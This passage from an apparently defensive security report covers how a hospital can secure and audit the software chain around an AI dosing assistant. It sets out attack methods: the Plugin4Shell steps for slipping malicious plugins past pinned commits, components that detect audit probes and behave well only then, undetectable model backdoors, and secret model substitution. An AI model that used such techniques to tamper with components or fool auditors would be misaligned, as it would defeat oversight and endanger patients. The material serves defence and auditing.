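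The October attack also shows that deleting a leaked key is not enough, because someone may already have copied it. Staff should revoke the key first and then confirm that it no longer works. The vendor's list of credentials should record where each one is stored. From such a record, LiteLLM's staff would have known that the leaked key gave access to a tool holding the owner's token.

### How AI middleware differs from ordinary software

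Trivy and Orion were attractive targets because they had broad access to their users' systems. Like them, a gateway holds valuable credentials, but it collects them as part of its normal work. Snyk points out that one compromised LiteLLM server can expose keys for several model providers. The gateway may also store users' logins for other services. LiteLLM's *May Townhall Updates* describes a feature that keeps login tokens for MCP servers in the gateway and adds them to tool calls, so users' own programs never hold them. This protects the tokens if a user's computer is compromised, but puts them all at risk if the gateway is.

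The October attackers took advantage of this. Cornelißen notes that their malware copied model-provider keys from the LiteLLM gateway's database. Credentials can also leak without an attack. In March, LiteLLM disclosed a bug in which some custom safety filters caused the gateway to write API keys to its logs, where administrators and users of monitoring software could read them. The hospital's vendor should set spending limits on its keys and give each gateway its own, so that it can cancel one gateway's keys without interrupting other products.

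AI middleware can also change the answers people rely on. The malicious code in LiteLLM version 1.82.7 ran inside the gateway program, where it could have changed a dose in a model's answer. Published accounts of the malware describe theft and remote control, not altered answers.

Altered answers are harder to deal with afterward than stolen keys, which a company can replace even if it doesn't know which ones the attacker used. Patients may already have received the wrong dose, and the hospital would have to work out which orders to recheck. To do that, it needs to know exactly when each version of the gateway was running, and it needs a record of the model's original answers stored where the gateway can't change it. Without that record, the safe choice is to have pharmacists recheck every order from the period when the compromised gateway was running, starting with patients who are still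 taking the drug.

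## Verifying where components came from

When version 1.10 of the records connector is released, hospital staff can wait three days, but they still have to check whether the file is the one the vendor built. Provenance is verifiable evidence of who built a component, from what source and by what process. Several frameworks produce this evidence, but all of them depend on someone comparing it with what they expected.

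### Hashes and pinned versions

SHA-256 is a widely used hash function, and nobody knows how to make a second file with the same hash as a given one. If the file staff are about to install has the same SHA-256 hash as the file they approved, it is the same file.

Pinning a component by version number is weaker than pinning it by hash, because a version number doesn't fix which file the download site sends. PyPI warns that the output of "pip freeze", a common command for listing installed Python packages, is not a secure lockfile because it records versions but no hashes. PyPI also advises projects to pin their build tools by commit hash, which identifies an exact snapshot of source code. Anyone who controls a repository can move a version label to different code, as the attackers did with Trivy.

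A matching hash doesn't show who wrote the code. The Hacker News' *Hackers Found a Way Around GitHub SHA Pinning* (2026) reports that attackers disguised malicious commits in GitHub's automation service despite pinned hashes. This is possible because of a long-known weakness in how GitHub stores a project together with other people's copies of it. GitHub can deliver a commit from an attacker's copy under the original project's name, and the hash will match even though the project's maintainers never accepted the code.

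### Plugin4Shell

A pin also fails if the installer never checks what it received. Coding agents install plugins from marketplaces, which often pin each plugin to a reviewed commit. On September 17, 2026, the security company AIR reported a way around these pins in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. The attack in AIR's *Plugin4Shell* works as follows:

1. A marketplace reviews a harmless plugin and pins its 40-character commit hash.
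2. Whoever controls the plugin's repository creates a branch, a named line of development, and gives it those same 40 characters as its name. The branch contains malicious code, and the attacker makes it the repository's default.
3. The agent downloads the repository and asks Git, the version-control program, for that name. Git chooses the branch over the commit.
4. The agent installs the malicious code and reports that it installed the pinned version.

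Gemini CLI had a variant of the flaw that involved a branch called FETCH_HEAD. Sakis (2026) reports in *Plugin4Shell* that Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so a user could receive the malicious code without clicking anything. Constantin (2026) explains in *Plugin4Shell* that the fix takes one line of code. After the download, the agent checks which commit is on the disk and stops if it differs from the pinned one.

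The attacker must control the plugin's repository, but that is realistic. AIR says it had earlier taken over the repositories behind 925 agent skills, which 134,000 agents used. A stronger limit is that GitHub rejects branch names that look like commit hashes, so the main attack needs a plugin hosted elsewhere, such as on Bitbucket. GitHub's rule doesn't stop the Gemini variant.

The vendors have publicly confirmed little of AIR's account. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared that account with the vendors' pages on September 27 and found no security advisory from any of the four.

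| Agent | Status according to AIR | Public evidence from the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | Fixed in 0.146.0 | The list of changes includes "Verify Git plugin SHA checkouts" |
| Claude Code | Fixed in 2.1.179; Anthropic confirmed this to AIR | Release notes do not mention it |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix | No relevant entry in the list of changes |
| Gemini CLI | Google will not fix it | Google is moving consumer users to another product |

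AIR sells its own plugin marketplace, so it benefits if others look unsafe. The Codex entry still makes the central finding credible, because OpenAI added the check that AIR said was missing. Sakis, citing The Register, wrote that no real attack was known as of September 21.

The assistant vendor's programmers should update their coding agents even if they pin every plugin. They should not rely on release notes to identify urgent updates, since Claude Code's notes left this one out.

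### Sigstore signatures and the public log

A digital signature links a file's hash to whoever holds a private key. Users need the matching public key to check the signature, and for years many could not find one. In 2023, PyPI dropped support for PGP, an older signature system, after an audit of three years of uploads. Only 36% of the keys could be used for a meaningful check. Even if those keys had made every signature, they would have covered only 0.3% of the uploaded files.

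Sigstore is a free service for signing software without permanent keys. When the connector vendor publishes a release, its automated release job creates a temporary key. GitHub confirms the job's identity with a token that names the repository and the workflow (the script the job runs). Sigstore then issues a certificate, valid for ten minutes, that links the key to that identity. The job signs the file's hash, records the signature in a public log and discards the private key.

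The log is a Merkle tree, which combines entries in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single hash remains. To prove that one entry is in a log of *n* entries, Sigstore supplies only about log₂ *n* hashes, or about 30 for a billion entries. Removing an old entry would change the final hash, which anyone who saved an earlier copy could notice. The log can't block a fraudulent signature, so the vendor has to watch the log for releases it didn't make.

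Anyone with an account can get a valid Sigstore signature, so an attacker's file could pass a check that only confirms the signature is valid. The hospital's software must therefore also check that the signature came from the vendor's repository and release workflow.

### in-toto and SLSA

A signature on a file shows who signed it, but not how it was made. The open framework in-toto adds signed statements about the steps that produced the file. Each statement lists files by hash and contains a claim about them, such as "this workflow built this file from this commit". A project owner can also sign a layout, which lists the required steps, who may perform each one, and which outputs must become the next step's inputs. If someone swaps a file between building and packaging, the hashes no longer match.

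SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a specification that grades such evidence. The current version, 1.2, has separate tracks for building software and for managing its source. SLSA's *Build* defines these levels, above a level 0 with no requirements:

- **Build L1:** a record exists of how the package was built, but it may be unsigned. It helps catch mistakes, such as a release from the wrong commit, and is trivial to forge.
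- **Build L2:** a hosted build platform generates and signs the record, which exposes tampering after the build.
- **Build L3:** the platform also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing key away from the project's own build steps. This protects against most tampering during the build.

According to SLSA, L3 greatly reduces the harm from stolen upload passwords. A thief could still upload a file, but could not produce the right record without a difficult attack on the build platform. This protects only users whose software rejects files without that record.

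The source track covers how people change the code. Level 2 requires a reliable history, level 3 requires continuous enforcement of technical controls, and level 4 adds review by a second person. SLSA notes that the repository's owner alone decides the approved process, so the hospital should read the vendor's rules as well as the level it claims. SLSA also plans a track for detecting tampering with the build environment, the kind of attack that SolarWinds suffered.

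### Trusted publishing

Trusted publishing lets a package site such as PyPI check who is uploading a release without relying on a permanent password. The vendor tells PyPI in advance which repository and workflow may publish the connector. At each release, GitHub signs a token describing the job, and PyPI compares it with the registered details. If they match, PyPI returns an upload token that lasts 15 minutes. The vendor can also require a person to approve each upload. The vendor must still delete its old upload tokens, because they continue to work.

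Trusted publishing prevents an attacker from publishing malware with a stolen PyPI token, but an attacker with stolen GitHub credentials can still publish through the approved pipeline, as happened in LiteLLM's October attack. Mozilla.ai, which develops a competitor to LiteLLM, therefore overstates the protection in *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* when it argues that trusted publishing "eliminates the attack vector entirely" and that a compromised developer account can't publish malware this way. Projects that adopt trusted publishing have to protect the repository at least as carefully as they once protected their PyPI credentials.

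### Reproducible builds

A build is reproducible if anyone who follows the same instructions on the same source gets a bit-for-bit identical file. An independent expert can then rebuild the connector and compare hashes, without trusting the vendor's build machine. Many builds fail this test for harmless reasons, such as including the current time in the file. The expert then has to unpack both files and examine the differences. Google's OSS Rebuild project, announced in 2025, automates this comparison for many popular packages and ignores known harmless differences.

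### Model signing

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released version 1.0 of its model-signing tool in April 2025. The tool hashes every file in a model's folder, lists the hashes and signs the list, so one signature covers the weights, the settings and the chat template. The developer can sign through Sigstore or with its own key.

Verification is weakest when models are redistributed. A volunteer who compresses a model creates a new file that the developer's signature doesn't cover. The volunteer can sign the new file, but that signature would be just as valid if the volunteer had also changed the template. If possible, the hospital should use a compressed version that the developer made and signed.

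| Framework | Who signs | What is signed | Who checks | If nobody checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned hash | Nobody | Nothing | Installer | The installer accepts whatever arrives |
| Sigstore | Release job or developer | The file's hash | User's verification tool | An unsigned file installs normally |
| in-toto | Project owner and whoever performs each step | The plan, and each step's inputs and outputs | User's verification tool | A swap between steps goes unnoticed |
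| SLSA Build L2 and L3 | Build platform | File hash, source and build process | User or package site | A file without a record installs normally |
| Trusted publishing | Build service, such as GitHub | The job's identity | Package site, automatically | Does not arise, but old tokens bypass it |
| Reproducible build | Nobody, though rebuilders may sign their results | The rebuilder's result, if anything | Anyone with the source | An altered build looks normal |
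| Model signing | Model developer | Hashes of all the model's files | Whoever loads the model | An altered template loads normally |

### From source to installation

Suppose the connector vendor keeps its source on GitHub and publishes the connector as a Python package on PyPI. Hospital staff can check version 1.10 at each step:

1. **Source.** One engineer proposes a change and another approves it. Staff confirm that the release comes from the vendor's main branch and that the records show two people.
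2. **Dependencies.** The build installs only packages in the lockfile, and the installer checks each hash. Staff compare the lockfile with version 1.9's and investigate any new package.
3. **Build.** A hosted platform turns the commit into a package file and signs a build record. Staff check that the record gives the right repository, workflow and commit, and that its hash matches the file.
4. **Publication.** PyPI checks the release job's identity before it accepts the upload. Staff check that the signature on PyPI comes from the same workflow and appears in the public log.
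5. **Comparison.** Staff, or an expert they hire, rebuild the package and compare the hashes. If the build isn't reproducible, they unpack the file and compare it with the source line by line.
6. **Approval.** After the three-day wait and the connector tests, staff copy the file to a private mirror, which is a local store of approved packages, and save its hash.
7. **Installation.** The production server can download only from the mirror, and its installer rejects any file whose hash differs from the saved one.

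LiteLLM's March releases would have failed at step 3, because no build platform had made them. The October release would have passed steps 3 and 4, but careful work at step 2 or 5 would probably have exposed it, because the pipeline had included code from another repository.

### The frameworks against four failures

In the next table, we assume that each framework was in use and the installing software refused anything that failed the check. The template case is the attack Fogel and colleagues demonstrated, while the other cases happened to real users.

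| Framework | LiteLLM release with a stolen token | Altered Claude Code extension | Template changed by a redistributor | Unauthorized edit to Grok's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned hash | Prevented for users of an earlier version | Prevented for users of an earlier version | Nothing on first download | Nothing |
| Sigstore, with the expected signer | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented by requiring the developer's signature | Nothing |
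| in-toto layout | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented, because the edit was not an approved step | Nothing |
| SLSA Build L3 | Prevented | Prevented | Revealed, if someone read where the template came from | Nothing |
| SLSA Source L4 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Prevented, if Grok loaded prompts only from the protected repository |
| Trusted publishing | Prevented, once LiteLLM deleted its old tokens | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
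| Reproducible build | Revealed | Nothing, because outsiders lack the source | Revealed by repeating the compression | Nothing |
| Model signing | Nothing | Nothing | Prevented by requiring the developer's signature | Nothing |

Most of the frameworks don't address the prompt edit because they cover released files, and xAI's employee changed a live setting. To benefit from the frameworks, a company has to release prompts the way it releases code.

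Pinning a hash can lock in a compromised version. Someone who first installed LiteLLM during the March attack and saved the hash would have pinned the malware.

### How many projects sign, and how many users check

According to PyPI's review of 2025, more than 50,000 of its roughly 700,000 projects used trusted publishing. About 17% of that year's uploads came with a signed statement of where the file came from, which PyPI calls an attestation. Many of the connector's indirect dependencies will therefore have no signature for the hospital to check.

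Figures on how often users check packages are scarcer, because the checking happens on their own computers. PyPI checks attestations when a project uploads them, but checking them later requires tools other than pip, the standard Python installer. Users of npm, the main JavaScript package site, have to run a command to check the signatures on packages they installed. The March attack gives one indirect measure. The 40–50% of LiteLLM installations that fetched the newest version can't have been comparing the file with a saved hash.

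*Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) examines what makes developers sign their packages. Signing became more common when a package site required it, and dedicated tools improved the quality of signatures, but news of attacks had little effect. The hospital should likewise set its installer to reject files that fail a check, because staff will sometimes forget to run an extra command.

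### Signing tool definitions and registry entries

The signature on a connector package doesn't cover tool descriptions that the connector generates or downloads while running. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes that a tool's provider sign each definition together with its version and the permissions it needs. The orchestrator would check the signature before showing the definition to the model, and any change would require a new version and fresh approval.

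Signing tool descriptions would hinder impostors who copy a trusted tool's name, as well as servers that change a description after approval. It would not stop a dishonest provider from signing a malicious description at the start, or from changing the code behind an accurate one. The hospital's daily hashes already detect changes to descriptions, but only after the fact. A signature checked on every use would also show whether the vendor had made the change.

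The official MCP Registry, which opened as a preview in September 2025, checks that a publisher controls the GitHub account or web domain in a server's name, but it provides no assurance about the server's code. Docker goes further by signing the ready-to-run copies of servers that it builds for its catalog. A registry could also sign each entry, including the package's hash and a hash of its tool definitions, so that the orchestrator could refuse a server that differed from its entry. For a remote server, the entry could cover the tool definitions but not the program behind them.

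### What valid provenance leaves open

Provenance shows where code came from but not whether its author meant well. In the XZ case, a perfect record would have correctly listed Jia Tan as an authorized maintainer. If the connector vendor is dishonest, its backdoored release will pass every signature check. But the signature makes it harder for the vendor to later deny making the release. The public log also discourages the vendor from sending one hospital a special version, because anyone monitoring the log could see the extra signature.

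Remote services are a larger gap for the hospital. The orchestrator runs in the vendor's cloud, so the vendor can supply a build record for version 4.2 while running something else, or change a setting that no build record covers. Remote attestation could show which program is running, but few vendors offer it. Until the assistant vendor does, the hospital should treat the vendor's build records as unverified statements about what is running.

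Instructions in ordinary language are seldom signed, although signing tools work on any file. After a pharmacist and an engineer approve a system prompt, the hospital's release job could sign it, and the orchestrator could refuse any prompt without that signature. People who edit prompts should not be able to run the signing job alone or turn off the check. Pharmacists could also sign dosing guidelines with an expiry date, and the retrieval software could exclude any unsigned or expired document.

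## Auditing components whose code is hidden or obfuscated

Provenance records can show the hospital who built the orchestrator, but not what it does with an order for bed 12. The assistant vendor runs the orchestrator in its own cloud and may not want customers to read the code. What an audit can establish then depends on how much access the vendor gives the auditor.

### What each level of access can establish

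| Access | What an auditor can establish | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | How the component handled the requests the auditor tried | Anything that happens only on other requests |
| Logs | How it handled past requests, including real ones | Whatever the supplier's software left out or recorded falsely |
| Deployed binary | Which files and addresses the program uses while under observation | Obfuscated logic; code that the program downloads later |
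| Source code | How it would handle rare requests, if the reviewers notice | Whether the running program came from this source |
| Source tied to the running program | That the reviewed code is handling the requests | Flaws the reviewers missed; outside services that the code calls |

In a black-box audit, the auditor sees only a system's inputs and outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every auditor should have at least this much access, because it works whatever is inside the system and gives concrete evidence about the actual system, which documents alone cannot provide.

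A binary is the machine-code file that a computer runs. Tools can turn it back into rough source code, but without the programmers' comments or most of the names they gave to variables and functions. Some suppliers also obfuscate their code by scrambling names, encrypting text or unpacking parts of the program only while it runs. Companies do this to protect trade secrets and malware authors do it to avoid detection, so an auditor can't tell from obfuscation alone whether a component is malicious.

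Auditors can detect some hidden behavior by observing a program as it runs. For MCP servers written in Python, the testing program by Ananto and colleagues can place 21 tracers inside the server to record operations such as opening a file or contacting an address. It has no tracers for JavaScript servers, so it relies mainly on their replies. If a connector copied a patient's chart to a stranger and then returned the correct weight, a tracer could detect the copying, but the reply would look normal.

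Tying source code to a running program takes a reproducible build and remote attestation, which few suppliers offer.

### The case for deeper access

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out that testing an AI system's inputs and outputs can miss backdoors and other unusual failures, because there are far too many possible inputs to test and auditors choose the ones they think are relevant. A developer who knows the test cases can also correct the answers to those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over the AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper, Ezell and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

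Black-box access also prevents auditors from studying the parts of a system separately. Suppose the hospital's orchestrator often drafts wrong doses and a filter blocks nearly all of them. A black-box test would show a low error rate, and nobody would realize that patients' safety depended on one filter setting. Casper and colleagues therefore also want auditors to see design documents, deployment details and the results of the developer's own tests. For the hospital, a list of the tests that the vendor's software has failed would be an easy way to decide where to look first.

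Many of the technical arguments for giving auditors access to a system's internals are about a model's weights, which researchers still find hard to interpret. The case for access to middleware code is stronger, because a programmer can read a line that changes the dose whenever the drug is enoxaparin.

### Suppliers' objections and possible compromises

Suppliers worry that an auditor will leak trade secrets. Casper and colleagues reply that other industries manage this risk. Financial auditors sign confidentiality agreements, and US law requires them to be independent of the companies they audit. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear sites. A software supplier could similarly let auditors read its code in a secure room on its own premises, without taking copies. The auditors should be able to build the program there and leave with its hash.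 The hash reveals nothing useful about the code but can later help identify the reviewed version.

The vendor can fairly object to sharing its logs on privacy grounds, since they contain data about other hospitals' patients. It can limit the auditor to the logs of this hospital's requests or provide a separate copy of the system with fictitious patients.

A connector that is safe only while nobody outside the company has read its code is a poor choice for a hospital. The supplier's own programmers have read the code and may change jobs, and Casper and colleagues note that competitors regularly try to recruit developers' staff. This weakens some suppliers' further argument that showing the code to outsiders would help attackers.

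Remote access is another compromise, in which the auditor sends analyses to the supplier's servers and receives the results but cannot copy the system. This works only if the supplier runs the analyses honestly. Trusted hardware could remove that condition. The supplier would load its source code into an enclave, the auditor would load an analysis program, and attestation would show each side what the other had agreed to run. Only the findings would leave the enclave. However, an automated analysis finds only the kinds of problems it was written to detect, and a human reviewer could not follow up a suspicion by reading more of the code.

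### How many probes a black-box audit needs

Suppose a component misbehaves in a share *p* of requests, and the auditor sends *n* independent probes drawn from the same mix as real requests. The chance that every probe looks fine is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the auditor needs

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p* when *p* is small. The table assumes one probe every ten seconds and a hospital that drafts 300 orders a day.

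| Share of requests that go wrong | Probes needed | Time to run them | Frequency in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 50 minutes | Three times a day |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 8 hours | Every three days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3.5 days | Once a month |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 35 days | Once in 11 months |

By the same formula, an auditor who finds nothing in 3,000 probes can be 95% confident that the rate is below about one in a thousand, but not that it is zero.

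These figures are correct only if the auditor recognizes every failure. If the scoring catches only half of the wrong orders, the audit needs twice as many probes. The probes also have to be different cases, because 50 cases sent 6,000 times each can expose only the faults that those 50 trigger.

Source code can reduce the number of probes an auditor needs by showing where to look. If one order in 10,000 is for a rare drug, and a fault affects one in ten of those orders, random testing would need 300,000 probes to find the fault. An auditor who had seen a special rule for the drug in the code would need about 30.

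### When the component can recognize the auditor

The calculation fails if the component behaves better during an audit. Let *r* be the share of probes that the component answers correctly because it recognizes them as probes. The auditor sees failures at a rate of *p*(1 − *r*) and needs 3/[*p*(1 − *r*)] probes. If the component recognizes 99% of the probes, finding a one-in-a-thousand fault takes 300,000 probes instead of 3,000, and if it recognizes all of them, no number of probes will reveal the fault.

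An audit can be easy to recognize, for example, when the patients have no medical history, the account is a week old, or the questions come from a published benchmark. The gateway that attacked only after 50 requests didn't need to identify the auditor.

Until 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected the conditions of a laboratory emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. In normal driving, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring the cars' emissions on the road.

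The hospital can similarly audit real orders. Each day, staff pick ten orders at random from those the assistant has already drafted, and a pharmacist recalculates them from the patients' records. The component has acted before anyone chooses the sample, so it can't treat those orders differently. Checking 3,000 orders at this rate would take 300 days, and some wrong orders would reach doctors in the meantime, so the method supplements testing before launch. It can't detect data theft, because theft leaves the orders unchanged.

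### Rice's theorem

Better analysis software cannot remove every limit on auditing. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program's behavior has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

The property "never files an overdose" is not trivial, and no algorithm can check it for every program. For any program P, one can write a new program that runs P in isolation and then files an overdose. The new program files an overdose exactly when P finishes, so a perfect overdose detector would reveal whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

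The theorem is about a single method that works on all programs, so it would not support a supplier who argued that auditing its code is pointless. Reviewers can still prove things about a particular program, especially a short one. For example, the part of the connector that compares a dose with a limit might be 20 lines long, and an expert could prove that it rejects every dose above the limit. An analysis tool may also return "don't know", and the buyer can reject any program that gets that result.

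### Undetectable backdoors in models

Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2022) proved a different kind of limit in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. In one construction, a dishonest company hired to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, hides a check for a digital signature in it. If the fine details of an input encode a valid signature, the model gives whatever answer the company wants. Without the company's secret key, finding an input on which the altered and honest models differ is as hard as forging a signature.

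If a random probe had a one-in-2¹²⁸ chance of containing a valid signature, the auditor would need about 10³⁹ probes to trigger the backdoor. A wrapper could contain the same kind of backdoor in ordinary code. But the result applies only to auditors who see only outputs. Someone who read the wrapper's source could find the signature check.

Another construction defeats even an auditor who has the complete model and its training data. The company follows the normal training procedure but secretly biases the random numbers it uses. The proof covers a technique called random Fourier features and assumes that a certain mathematical problem is hard. The researchers have a similar result for a simple neural network, but not for large language models.

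The work shows that an inspection that finds nothing can't always rule out a backdoor. It doesn't show that backdoors are common, or that inspectors can't find cruder ones. An undetectable backdoor also doesn't give a model new permissions, so the connector would still reject an order for 132 milligrams, whatever caused the model to draft it.

### Detecting a substituted model

The hospital pays for a particular model, but a gateway could send some requests to a cheaper one and keep the difference. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that most simple checks are easy to defeat:

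- A system prompt can often make a model claim to be a different one.
- Classifiers trained to tell a model's text from that of a compressed copy were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing.
- On a general-knowledge benchmark, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% and its compressed copy 77.8%.
- A statistical comparison of the two sets of answers was no better than chance when 20% of the answers came from the compressed copy.

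A dishonest operator can also recognize well-known test questions and send only those to the real model. The probabilities a model assigns to each token are a stronger signal, but several providers did not release them, and the auditor needs a copy of the real model for comparison. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that uses queries that are hard to recognize, but it also needs a local copy of the real model, so it can't be used for most commercial models.

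A newer method needs only ordinary access to the real model through its official API. In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ask the model for obscure numerical facts at the edge of what it knows. They keep the questions it answers the same way every time, even if the answer is wrong, because other models are unlikely to make the same mistakes. Even the real model will not always repeat its earlier answers, so they measure how often it differs from them. They then put the same questions to the suspect service and count the answers that differ. If the real model could differ up to 10% of the time, for example, 16 or more differences in 100 answers would raise an alarm.

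In tests on 16 commercial models, the method caught all 155 substitutions that could plausibly save an operator money or trouble, and raised no false alarms in 16 honest cases. With so few honest cases, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 17%. In simulations where only 15% of requests went to a substitute model, the method still had a 95% chance of detecting it. Auditing GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67 once the questions were ready. In an audit of 28 services on six real platforms, seven gave answers inconsistent with the advertised model.

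Fang and colleagues can generate fresh questions for each audit, so a gateway can't memorize a list, but they say the method is not secure against an operator who recognizes every probe. The hospital's normal requests are all about medication, so a gateway would easily detect questions about obscure facts. The vendor should therefore also send copies of ordinary dosing requests through the gateway and directly to the provider, and compare the orders.

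A model provider could instead use attested hardware to prove which model it is running. Cai and colleagues found that this reduced a busy server's output by less than 3%, but a customer can't introduce it without the provider's cooperation.

### Unofficial resale services

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", which sell access to commercial models without documenting where they get it. They identified 17 such services, used in 187 academic papers. Fifteen were run by individuals who did not clearly identify themselves, and four had closed by the time the researchers wrote up their results.

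Researchers tested eight models on each of three popular services, for 24 combinations. They sent each one a fixed set of questions and compared the answers with a database of known models. Eleven combinations matched a model other than the advertised one. In a trial where the researchers knew which model was running, this fingerprinting method wrongly flagged 3% of services running the advertised model and missed 5% of substitutions. False alarms at that rate would explain only about one of the 11 mismatches. A second test, which compared the overall distribution of answers, had a false-alarm rate of 4.7% and missed 18.7% of substitutions.

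The fingerprints are less reliable for identifying which model replaced the advertised one. On two services, answers sold as GPT-5 most resembled those of a small open-weight model, yet both services scored only 2 to 8 points below the real GPT-5 in a mathematics competition. A model that small would probably have done much worse. Four of the 11 mismatches pointed to a larger or newer model than the advertised one, so not every substitute was cheap.

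Passing an identity test did not guarantee good answers either. All three services matched the fingerprint for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a hospital that checked only the model's identity would have accepted them. But the model scored 83.8% on medical exam questions through Google and about 37% through each service. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services used the real model with its reasoning reduced or turned off to save money.

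### Tools that do not match their descriptions

The Model Context Protocol does not check that a tool's description, which the model relies on, matches its code. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers. They found mismatches in 9.93% of the tools, and 35% of the servers had at least one. One tool was described as providing weather forecasts but returned exchange rates.

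Most mismatches look like poor documentation. The most common type, at 35.4%, was a description that overstated what the code could do. About a quarter involved undeclared side effects, such as changing stored data or sending information to an outside address. In the hospital, a chart-reading tool that also reported each query to an analytics company would be in this group.

The researchers had a language model compare each tool's description with its code to find mismatches. They asked the model in one prompt whether the two were consistent and in another whether they were inconsistent, then used a third prompt to resolve any conflicting answers. People then checked 400 results, half of which the model had flagged. Of the flagged tools, 96% had a mismatch.

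The checker's reported recall, the share of real mismatches it found, was 97.5%, but this is too high for the full collection. Reviewers found mismatches in five of the 200 passed tools they reviewed. If the same share applies to all of the roughly 15,100 tools the checker passed, it missed about 380 mismatches and found about 1,830, for a recall of about 83%.

Existing security scanners did much worse. The best of four flagged 50 of the 197 confirmed mismatches. The comparison favors the new checker, which helped select the sample, and the scanners were also designed to find other problems. The checker needs source code and follows calls between functions only to a limited depth, so it can miss behavior deeper in the program or on a remote server.

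### How far scanners disagree

A supplier may offer a clean scan in place of access to its code. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) tested two scanners on 120 malicious servers built for the study, ten for each of 12 kinds of attack. One scanner, mcp-scan, detected four of the 120. It caught only servers with malicious tool descriptions, so a supplier could evade it by keeping the descriptions clean and putting the malicious behavior in the code.

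Scanners that use AI to read the code can produce many false positives. In Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All*, an AI agent reported 17,558 vulnerabilities across about 19,000 MCP servers. A second agent removed obvious errors, which left just over 15,000. When another company's model reviewed a random sample of 2,287, it upheld only 438, or 19%.

Chen, An and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking MCP Security*, tested the reliability of scanners on a large collection of running MCP servers, and Ananto and colleagues summarize the result as wide disagreement. More detailed figures exist for agent skills, which consist mostly of written instructions. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, compared three scanners on 61,990 skills in a public registry and found that they disagreed on 23,702 (38%).

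To check the scanners, two people independently reviewed 180 skills without seeing the scanners' verdicts, then resolved their disagreements. The scanners caught between 21.7% and 61.1% of the skills that the reviewers thought needed a closer look. That category is broader than malware, so a scanner that looks only for malware would score low even if it worked as intended. The reviewed skills came from a pool of 276 whose exact files the researchers could verify, and that pool may not represent the registry.

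Suppose 10% of add-ons need a closer look and each scanner wrongly flags 10% of the others. A clean result from the best of these scanners would lower the chance that an add-on needs a closer look from 10% to 4.6%, while a clean result from the worst would lower it only to 8.8%. The hospital can use scanners to find reasons to reject a component, but should not accept one because a scan was clean.

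Audit results also go out of date quickly. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports 41.6% turnover within three days among MCP servers reachable from the internet, so a server may be gone within days of its audit.

### Replace it, strip its authority or refuse the deployment

Before an audit begins, the hospital should write down the worst harm the component could cause, the highest failure rate *p* it will accept, and the evidence that would show the component meets that standard. Otherwise, staff may be tempted to accept whatever the supplier offers. Testing outputs can be enough to check for honest mistakes if the hospital can run 3/*p* realistic probes, but it is not enough if the supplier might be dishonest. Ruling out deliberate misbehavior as far as possible requires reviewing the source code and verifying that the running program matches it.

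If the hospital can't get the evidence it needs, it should first try to replace the component with one it can audit, or do without the component. If neither is practical, it should remove enough of the component's authority that the harm it could do would be acceptable even if it were hostile. If the hospital can't do that either, it should refuse the deployment.

| Component | Likely evidence | Decision |
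|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Outputs only; the company withholds its version | Replace it with a direct connection to the model provider |
| Wrapper | Source code, but no proof that it is what runs | Replace it with a short program that passes on the doctor's words |
| Output filter | Outputs and logs | Let it block or flag answers, but not rewrite them |
| Commercial model | Outputs only | Let it propose orders, but not sign them |
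| Orchestrator | Source code in a secure room, but no proof that it is what runs | Limit what it can do through the connector; refuse if the vendor won't accept the limits |

The hospital should make these decisions before it signs the contract, while it can still choose another vendor. A promise to give access after launch is worth little, because by then doctors will depend on the assistant.

A component can be acceptable in one product and not in another. The hospital might accept an orchestrator it can only partly audit if a doctor signs every order and the connector checks every dose. It should refuse a version that programs infusion pumps directly, because a patient could receive an overdose before anyone had seen the order.

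## Limiting harm when a component fails or is compromised

Even after the audits, the hospital can only partly check the orchestrator and can't check the commercial model's inner workings at all. It should assume that some component will fail while doctors are using the assistant, and arrange the other components so that the failure harms few patients and staff notice it soon.

### Separating the order from its approval

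The component that composes an action should not be able to approve it. In the hospital, the model and the orchestrator compose the order, and a doctor signs it in the records system with a login the assistant never has. If doctors could sign by typing "yes" in the chat, a compromised orchestrator could send the "yes" itself.

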